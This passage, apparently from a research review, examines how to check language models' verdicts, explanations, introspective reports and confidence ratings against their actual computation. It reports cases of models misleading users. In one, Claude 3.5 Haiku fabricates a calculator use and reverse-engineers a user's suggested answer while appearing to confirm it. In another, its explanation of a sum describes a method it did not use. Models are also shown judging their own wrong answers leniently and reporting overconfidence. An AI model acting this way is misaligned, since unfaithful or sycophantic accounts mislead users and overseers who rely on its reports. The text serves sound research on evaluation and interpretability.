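The experiment used only four prompts, a banana in two colours and a sum with two different numbers, on one small model, Haiku. Haiku answered all four correctly, so none of them shows a contradiction between what it computes and what it approves. Kamath and colleagues name heads by their role on the prompt under study, and don't expect them to play only that role elsewhere. Other researchers have found that circuits can differ between variants of a single task, so the same heads may not judge a historical claim or a line of code. It's reasonable to conclude that a model can judge a statement without first producing the answer itself, but we don't know how often larger models do so.

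### Verdicts from other models and on harder problems

Research on other models mostly looks at behaviour. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), it usually finds that models verify an answer more easily than they generate one. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which generation outpaced verification, and a test of factual questions on which Qwen-2 showed no gap. Single-digit sums are also a natural exception. Verification has an advantage when testing an answer takes less work than finding it, but no way of testing 5 + 8 = 13 is much quicker than adding the numbers.

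Whether a verdict helps at all can depend on which model gives it. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small open-weight models solve each problem four times. The baseline was the most common of the four answers. When the answers differed, a checker judged whether the solution behind each one was sound, and a fixed rule chose among them. The researchers kept the prompt, the solutions and the rule the same and changed only the checker. They also let the stronger checker reason freely instead of filling in a structured form. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and engineering entrance exams (JEEBench).

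| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that solved the problem | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| A stronger model, structured form | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| A stronger model, free reasoning | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues trace the losses to leniency: the solvers judged their own solutions to be sound about ten times as often as the independent checker did. They also give a rule for when a verdict should overturn a vote. Let $\Lambda$ be the probability that the checker approves a correct answer divided by the probability that it approves a wrong one. If $\rho_m$ is the odds that the majority answer is right and $\rho_c$ the odds for its rival, approval of the rival justifies a switch only when

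$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho_m}{\rho_c}$$

Suppose majority answers are right 80 percent of the time (odds of 4) and rivals 20 percent (odds of 1/4). The checker then needs a $\Lambda$ above 16. A model that approves 90 percent of wrong answers has a $\Lambda$ of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if it approves every correct one, so its approval is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. Its rejections can still be informative, because a model that approves nearly everything may reject an answer only when something is plainly wrong.

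The stronger checker was both a different model and a more capable one, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of using a different model. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six still accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of the other models. Shared blind spots or a familiar style of answering could explain this.

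A model can also be right to reject an answer without having found the error in it. *When Verification Fails* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge its own answers to hard mathematics and science questions, and counted a rejection as valid only if the model's reasoning identified the actual error. The paper warns that a model may check only the most obvious condition an answer must meet. Training another model, Qwen3-8B, on examples that required every condition to hold made it reject more claims overall but did not improve its reasoning about them.

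Models that reason at length before a verdict can get around the layer problem. If such a model writes "5 + 8 = 13" before it judges "5 + 8 = 16", the 13 enters at the first layer as part of the text, so the middle layers can compare it with the 16. Writing the sum does through the text what the intervention from layer 22 to layer 1 did inside the network. This may be part of why reasoning models had far lower contradiction rates when they judged their own examples of concepts, although nobody has traced their circuits on that task.

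Reasoning models do recheck their work in this way. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sorts their checks into kinds that include redoing an earlier step, testing a result against the conditions of the problem and looking for a counterexample. Redoing a step is recomputation, so a reasoning model that calls an answer "correct" may be relying on a recomputation even when the tester asked only for a verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, so size alone isn't what limits their accuracy.

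### When to ask for a recomputation

A model that solves a problem again to check an answer should not see that answer first. *SVSR* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, compared two ways of checking an answer. Solving the problem again was more accurate overall than trying to prove the answer wrong, but it was strongly biased towards confirming the answer. The paper attributes this bias to the influence of the earlier reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this influence when they built their test problems. They had verifying models solve each new problem without seeing the proposed answer, and discarded the problem if the answers disagreed.

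For "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the procedure is short:

1. Give the model only the problem, or the text up to "5 + 8 =", in a fresh conversation.
2. Let a program compare the result with the total in the equation.
3. Let the program compare the result with the number in the final sentence as well.

All four small models would catch this error because they add the numbers correctly. A tester who can read a model's logits doesn't need a new conversation and can instead compare each digit in the existing text with the digit the model predicted there.

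Let $a$ be the probability that the model approves a given wrong answer, and $s$ the probability that it produces the same wrong answer when it solves the problem again. Solving the problem again catches more errors than asking for a verdict when $s < a$. For the planted sums, $s$ is close to 0 and $a$ is high, so solving again catches many more. For a pretrained model that writes 3 − 8 = 5 every time at temperature 0, $s$ is 1, so solving again can't catch the error. Asking the model whether 3 or 8 is larger would work better.

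Errors of this second kind also occur in longer problems. Agrawal and colleagues changed one condition in each of their problems, in some cases so that the obvious method could still be carried out but gave a wrong answer. One problem was originally about the distance a man covers in seven days, and the changed version required his distance for a single day. A model that still uses the familiar method will get the same wrong number each time. It is better to check such an answer with a different model, or to ask about the condition itself, such as which period the distance should cover.

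Recomputing an answer also produces false alarms, because it flags a correct answer whenever the new attempt is wrong. On problems that the model solves only half the time, it would flag about half of the correct answers. Asking the model for a verdict is often more practical for these problems, especially if the tester asks for a specific check, such as substituting a solution back into its equation. A verdict also suits questions with many acceptable answers, where a second attempt may differ from the first without either being wrong.

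Before relying on verdicts, a tester can estimate $a$ by planting errors in solutions known to be correct. Some of these errors should change a value everywhere it appears, because a test using only errors that leave two numbers in disagreement would have made Qwen-2.5-Math look almost perfect. The tester can't estimate $s$ from planted errors and needs problems that the model got wrong by itself.

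## Checking an answer against the explanation given for it

A model can solve a problem correctly and then describe a method it did not use. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also asked the model how it had found the answer. The trace shows which features make up the model's two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit:

- Features for adding a number near 57 lead to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
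- Features for a number ending in 9 lead to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate is off by 3 here, and the method would still work if it were off by 4. The method needs no carrying because the estimate is of the whole sum, which includes whatever the ones add to the tens.

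When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens to get 9. They traced the 95 again in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the new wording had not made the model switch to the school method.

The explanation is partly right, since adding 6 and 9 matches the second path. But it leaves out the estimate and includes a carry that appears in neither path. A researcher could test the two accounts by replacing the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 1 plus ends in 1". The method Haiku described would then have no carry and give 82, while the traced paths would combine "near 92" with "ends in 2" and give 92.

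Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add in one way and to explain addition in another. This is plausible, but they traced how the model produced the answer, 95, and not how it produced the explanation, so their account of where the explanation comes from is an inference. If it is correct, suppressing the estimate should change the model's answer but not its explanation about carrying.

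An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the answer. (The faithfulness score for circuits measures something else.) Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the method described is a good one, so a correct description of how to add is unfaithful if the model got its answer another way.

### Three pieces of written reasoning

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Models also write reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help produce the answer because the model reads it while writing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases of chain-of-thought reasoning in Haiku.

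In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the traced paths contained the same calculation, so the written step was faithful.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the trace and concluded that the model was guessing. They added that the guess might still reflect some knowledge, because the cosine of a randomly chosen number is more likely to be close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

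The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the trace showed that it got this value by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, as if it had confirmed the user's result.

Interventions supported this reading. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. A suggested answer did not have this effect on the square root problem, where the model sometimes expressed doubt about its work but always reached 8.

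A reader could easily have missed that the model obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 would pass a rough check.

The traces show how Haiku used the suggested answer but not why the model attended to it, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The conclusion about the invented calculator is weaker than the one about the suggested answer, since it depends on finding nothing with a method that misses a lot. Lindsey and colleagues note that they had a clear guess about each case before they looked, which makes the investigation easier than auditing a model for an unknown fault. Three chosen cases can't show how often written reasoning is unfaithful. Measuring that takes behavioural tests on many prompts.

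### Whether text can report parallel computation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that mismatches like these follow partly from the design of transformers. Their argument has four steps:

1. A transformer produces an answer through many components that work at the same time.
2. Written reasoning presents one step after another.
3. A single sequence of steps can capture at most one of the paths that influenced the answer.
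4. Written reasoning will therefore usually leave out causes that matter.

They give the example of 24 ÷ 3. A model might describe long division while some of its attention heads recall the answer as a fact, others connect it to the multiplication table for 8, and others divide. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models, such as Llama-2 7B, but expect the problem to persist in larger ones because the architecture is the same.

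The third step is too strong. Haiku could have written, "I estimated the sum at about 92 and separately worked out that it ends in 5." That sentence describes two parallel paths even though its words come one after another, just as a sentence can describe two people working at the same time.

For Barez and colleagues, too, a faithful account can be a simplified causal model of the computation rather than a full report. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. A summary can meet these four conditions while leaving out most of what happened inside the network, so parallel computation alone doesn't make faithful explanations impossible.

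By this standard, the two unfaithful explanations differ in severity. Barez and colleagues describe cases like the addition of 36 and 59 as "lossy, not false", meaning the explanation omits a cause but may still be useful once someone has validated it. This seems a little generous, because Haiku also reported a carry that the researchers didn't find. The cosine case is much worse, because the user's suggestion decided the result and the model could have said so in a few words.

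Redundancy poses a harder problem than parallel computation. If two paths can each produce the answer on their own, blocking just one changes nothing. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. An explanation that includes only one of the paths would identify a real cause but lead a reader to expect, wrongly, that blocking it would change the answer. A faithful explanation would have to include the fact that either path was enough.

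Text can also describe two separate paths, but to write that description, the model would need a mechanism that picks up information about both paths and passes it to whatever produces the explanation. The main obstacle is therefore getting access to that information, rather than the form of language.

Many researchers already rely on a model's written reasoning to show how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning by how they used it. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

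### Whether models can predict themselves

Researchers usually test whether a model has access to its internal states by comparing it with an outside observer. The model has privileged access if it can report facts about itself that an observer with the same behavioural data can't. People often have less privileged access than they assume. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

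In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence would be even. At first, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

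To test for privileged access, researchers trained GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama 3.1 70B that Llama had received. Llama then predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. However, models trained in this way still struggled to predict the third word of their output or properties of a long text such as a story.

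Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, computing its answer internally and then reporting a property of that answer. If so, the prediction and the answer share a mechanism, which makes the prediction reliable but doesn't help the model explain how it got the answer. A model could run its addition circuits, find 95 and correctly predict that it would give an odd number, without having any information about how those circuits work.

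The 17-point advantage has another possible explanation. Llama is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is to Llama, so it may predict itself better for the same reason that a close relative would. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that controls for similarity. They gave 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no special training, pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For each pair they measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

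$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better and measured its preference between the two possible replies. Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured by probability, and larger ones were more accurate when asked.

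A model's replies might agree only weakly with its own probabilities but still match them better than they match another model's. To test this, Song and colleagues compared each model's replies with the probabilities of every model, including near-copies such as versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in their random starting weights. The more similar two models were, the better the replies of one matched the probabilities of the other. After accounting for this similarity, they found that a model's replies had no additional tendency to match its own probabilities.

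Results from 2026 are also divided. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access.

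*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations. A model's own explanation helped outside models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. This held in every model family tested, including Gemma 3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. However, the substitute explanations always came from another family, and therefore from less similar models. Song and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too, and a fairer comparison would use a near-copy of the same model.

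*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models say about themselves with how they behave in other contexts. The descriptions were largely generic, and more capable models did not describe themselves more accurately. Together, these studies suggest that a model has at most a small advantage over similar models in describing its own behaviour.

### Detecting an injected concept

Another group of experiments changes a model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too. In a later single-author paper, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this design:

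1. Record the model's activations as it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its network.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. This rules out answers that the model inferred from its own text. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

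In some failures, linked outputs contradicted each other. After the vector for "ocean" was injected, the model wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept had affected the second sentence, but not the model's answer about whether it detected anything.

In a related experiment that comes closer to ordinary explanations, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept it as intended. Its account of why the word was there thus depended on earlier activations and not just on the text. But the account was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention, so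 access to an internal state doesn't guarantee a true explanation.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied it in Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the share of injection trials in which each model reported an injection and the share in which it also named the concept.

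| Model | Study | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

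The rates for Qwen and Llama are from the best layer for each column and exclude incoherent replies. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. The last row shows the effect of removing a direction associated with refusing requests, which suggests that Gemma's training to deny having thoughts hides much of the ability. The ability also appears to come from training after pretraining, since the pretrained Gemma reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one.

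### Separate mechanisms for detecting and naming

Models often detected that something had changed but couldn't name it. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 74.8 percent of cases. If the model were reading the concept imperfectly, its wrong guesses should have resembled the right one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the signal of an injection carries little information about which concept was injected.

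The researchers then put the name of the concept into the model's earlier reply as a hint. At the layer where the hint helped most, it raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by 17.7 percentage points, while detection rose by at most 11.4 points. The hint improved naming more than detection at every layer, so the effects differ in degree and don't show a double dissociation.

Studies of the models' internals support the separation more directly. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, features soon after the point of injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise favour the answer "No". Naming the concept relies mostly on other components in later layers. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the model had to report whether an intervention had occurred and where in the text. One set of components influenced whether it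 reported an intervention, and another influenced which position it named.

Largely separate mechanisms produce the linked outputs "I detect an injected thought" and "the thought is about bread." A tester who confirms that a model detected an injected thought can't assume that the model's description of it is right.

A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection by default, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its activations. These signs weakened in the final layers, as in a readout failure. When the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage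 points.

### Introspection or a response to something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these experiments don't separate awareness of an injection from a general response to anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they didn't alter its activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed the original test, but often reported these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection, and Llama did little better than chance.

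Lederman and Mahowald found a similar problem in their own controls. At one setting, Qwen under injection reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so they think a real effect remains.

Singh and colleagues also question a different design, in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the models, so success on this task doesn't require access to any internal state. The injection experiments are better in this respect, because they change the activations while keeping the text the same.

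Even perfect detection wouldn't show what kind of mechanism produces it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The report would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but the rule wouldn't involve any representation of that state as the model's own. This distinction matters less than accuracy for someone checking explanations, because an accurate report is useful even if the mechanism behind it involves no understanding. Training might make such reports much more accurate. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites a trained model that detected steering towards new concepts with high accuracy and no false alarms.

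The more serious limitation is that detecting an injection is a different task from explaining an answer. The two paths that add 36 and 59 are part of the model's normal activity, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity would not detect them. None of these experiments shows a model correctly reporting the steps of an ordinary calculation it performed internally. The best-supported conclusion is that some models have limited, unreliable access to some of their states, and that a fluent answer to "how did you get that?" is weak evidence that they have used that access.

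### Asking for predictions instead

A better question is whether a specific change to the prompt would change the answer, because the tester can make the change and compare the answers. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that runs such tests at scale. One model flags an unexpected response by another, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and compares repeated responses before and after each edit.

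In one example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short function for generating random numbers, with parameters called "max" and "min". It stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. If asked why it made the mistake, Gemma could give any number of plausible explanations, but its answer to "If the parameters were called a and b, would your description of the range change?" can be checked against the experiment, which shows that the right answer is yes.

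These questions have the same form:

- "If I removed the answer I suggested, would yours change?"
- "If the applicant were ten years older and nothing else changed, would you make the same recommendation?"
- "Suppose someone asked you this question in a new conversation. Would your answer be A or B?"

An explanation can supply the questions. If a model names one factor as decisive, the tester can ask what would happen without that factor, and also what would happen without a factor the model called irrelevant. The procedure has four steps:

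1. Choose about as many edits that should change the answer as edits that should not. Otherwise a model that always answers "no" could score well.
2. Ask the model for a yes-or-no prediction about each edit.
3. Run the original and edited prompts several times each in fresh conversations.
4. Count how often the predictions are wrong, and compare this with the result of always guessing the most common outcome.

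The error rate in the last step is how often the model's predictions contradict its behaviour. Because small shifts can come from random variation, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They discarded the cases in between.

The tester should also give the conversation to a different model and ask it for the same predictions. In one set of tests, models with extra training in making such predictions did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. If an outside model predicts equally well, the tester has no reason to think the model's own predictions draw on inside information.

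Anyone who can run an edit can see the outcome without the model's prediction, but comparing the two shows how far to trust the model's account in similar cases where the edit is impossible or impractical to run. Predictions also constrain the model more than open explanations do. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations instead, the explanations helped weaker outside models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

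Testing predictions can show that an explanation is false only when the explanation implies behaviour that differs from the model's. The reasoning that ended at the user's suggested 4 would fail this test, because removing or changing the suggestion changes the answer. "I carried the 1" would pass, because carrying gives the same correct answer as Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59 and for nearly any other sum a tester might try. Finding out which method the model used requires intervening on its features.

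## Checking a claim against the confidence attached to it

A model can also state how sure it is of an answer. A rating of 95 percent is accurate if about 95 percent of the answers with that rating are right, but a tester without an answer key can't check this directly. The tester can instead compare three measures of confidence in the same answer:

- Token probability is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer.
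- Sample agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.
- Verbal confidence is the degree of certainty that the model states in words or numbers when asked.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence as interchangeable, because either can be accurate when the other is not.

Most answers have several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so testers often take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens of answer $y$ to question $x$:

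$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T}$$

For a one-token answer sampled at temperature 1, the share of samples that agree on an answer estimates its token probability. The two can differ for longer answers, because rewordings such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability but count as the same answer. If a model reasons before it answers, the token probability also depends on the reasoning in that run, while agreement across repeated runs reflects many different chains of reasoning.

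### Calibration error and AUROC

Confidence can be wrong in its scale or in its ranking of answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the scale. The tester sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

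AUROC measures how well the ratings rank right answers above wrong ones, with ties counting half. It is the same measure as the AUC used for probes.

Suppose a model rates five answers at 90 percent and gets four right, then rates five at 60 percent and gets two right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. There are 24 ways to pair one of the six right answers with one of the four wrong ones. The right answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs, the same rating in 10 and a lower one in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

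If the model had rated all ten answers at 60 percent, the ECE would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5, so the ratings would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. Halving the original ratings would leave the AUROC at 0.71 but raise the ECE to 0.225. A tester with an answer key can improve calibration by converting the ratings to new values, but no conversion that keeps their order can improve the AUROC.

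### How a model forms a rating

Kumaran and colleagues studied verbal confidence mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. They gave the model each question with its own earlier answer and had it choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma had answered 77.4 percent of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

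The request for a rating comes after the line break that follows the answer, so nothing at the line break can depend on it. The researchers ran four main tests to show that the model stores information about confidence there and retrieves it later:

1. For steering, they subtracted the average activations for 25 answers rated "No chance" from those for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction did not simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the last token of the prompt, where the model writes its rating, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35.
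2. For patching, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence. Restoring them one token later recovered none.
3. For the swap test, they moved line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had smaller effects, so the line break carries information about confidence as well as about the answer's content.
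4. For attention blocking, they stopped one position from reading another and counted how many ratings changed.

The table gives the results of attention blocking with a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token reads the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | – |
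| Last prompt token reads the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reads the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers is consistent with information passing from the answer through the line break to the rating. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct connection from the line break to the last token had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information also travelled through the more than 100 tokens in between.

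Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, although steering affected it less. Magistral Small 24B, which reasons in writing before it answers, also stored usable information about confidence at the line break. But replacing that information with an average did not disrupt Magistral's ratings, although it had disrupted Gemma's. Probes could also read Magistral's confidence from the end of its written reasoning, so the model probably had a second source of that information.

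The prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before. This may have led the model to evaluate that answer, so the experiments don't show whether a model forms the same kind of rating in an ordinary conversation.

### Partly separate from the answer

Steering, patching or averaging the activations at the position that produces the answer's first token did not change the confidence rating. But with the longer prompt, 70 percent of ratings changed when the researchers blocked all later positions from attending to the answer's tokens. The answer and the rating are therefore partly separate but still connected.

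This finding shows that the rating and the choice of answer use activations at different positions. But the same attention heads and MLP layers run at every position, so they may still produce both.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the ratings merely repeat token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

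However, the extra 38 percent could include anything that predicts the rating, such as how familiar the topic is. It also did not make the ratings better at identifying errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the log-probability.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results using a theory of human confidence. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who has to decide whether a pattern is moving left or right. The person's choice $a$ depends on internal evidence $X_{\text{act}}$, and their confidence depends on evidence $X_{\text{conf}}$. If $d$ is the true direction, confidence is the probability that the choice was right:

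$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a)$$

In a first-order account, the same evidence drives both a choice and the confidence in it, so $X_{\text{conf}} = X_{\text{act}}$. Confidence in a choice between two options then cannot fall below 50 percent, because evidence favouring the other option would have changed the choice. Under this account, a person could feel unsure about a choice but could not recognise it as a mistake.

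In a second-order account, the evidence behind confidence, $X_{\text{conf}}$, is a separate, noisy sample that correlates with $X_{\text{act}}$, the evidence behind the choice. People judge their own choice much as they would judge someone else's, and can conclude that it was probably wrong. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, a stronger correlation between the two samples made errors harder to detect, even when the accuracy of the choices and the precision of the confidence evidence stayed the same. Some separation between the samples can therefore be an advantage for a confidence rating, as it can for a verdict.

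The second-order account also predicts that people's actions inform their confidence, because an action is a clue to the evidence behind it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people judged their own accuracy more efficiently when they had information about their response. The answer's tokens may play a similar role in Gemma, since the rating depends on them.

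The null result at the position before the answer counts against a simple first-order account of Gemma, but it doesn't establish the second-order one. Fleming and Daw describe an intermediate model, in which new evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the old:

$$X_{\text{conf}} = X_{\text{act}} + X_{\text{new}}$$

This model can detect errors too, and reading a finished answer could supply new evidence. Low confidence ratings don't settle the question either. A trivia question has many possible answers, so even a first-order model can have less than 50 percent confidence in its best guess.

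### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Gemma's confidence ratings were informative, but many models give high ratings to almost every answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum ratings more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components responsible in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. To measure its leaning before it wrote a rating, the researchers compared the average logits $z_c$ of a set $H$ of high ratings (70 to 99) and a set $L$ of low ones (0 to 30), using the first token of each rating $c$:

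$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the true one and kept the cases where $D$ fell sharply. They then used edge attribution to identify the connections, or edges, responsible for the difference. Keeping only the 3,000 most important edges, less than 0.6 percent of the total, reproduced roughly 70 percent or more of the effect. Removing them lowered $D$ by 74 to 79 percent on the two sets of open-ended questions. In Qwen, the most important components were nearly all MLP layers in the last third of the network. In Llama, they were a few attention heads and MLP layers from the middle onwards.

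A control experiment suggests why a true answer can lower a model's confidence. The researchers replaced Qwen's errors, such as the answer that the politician Henry Feilden was an architect, with four kinds of answer and repeated the search for components each time.

| Replacement answer | Example | Average fall in $D$ | Original top ten components found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | 8.50 | 10 |
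| Another name for the true answer | political leader | 8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | 8.68 | 7 |

Replacing Qwen's answer with "board game" lowered the model's confidence about as much as replacing it with the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, right or wrong.

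The conclusion applies to the selected cases. In other cases, replacing a wrong answer with the true one raised confidence, and a search on those cases found none of the same top ten components. Qwen may therefore have another mechanism that responds to correct answers.

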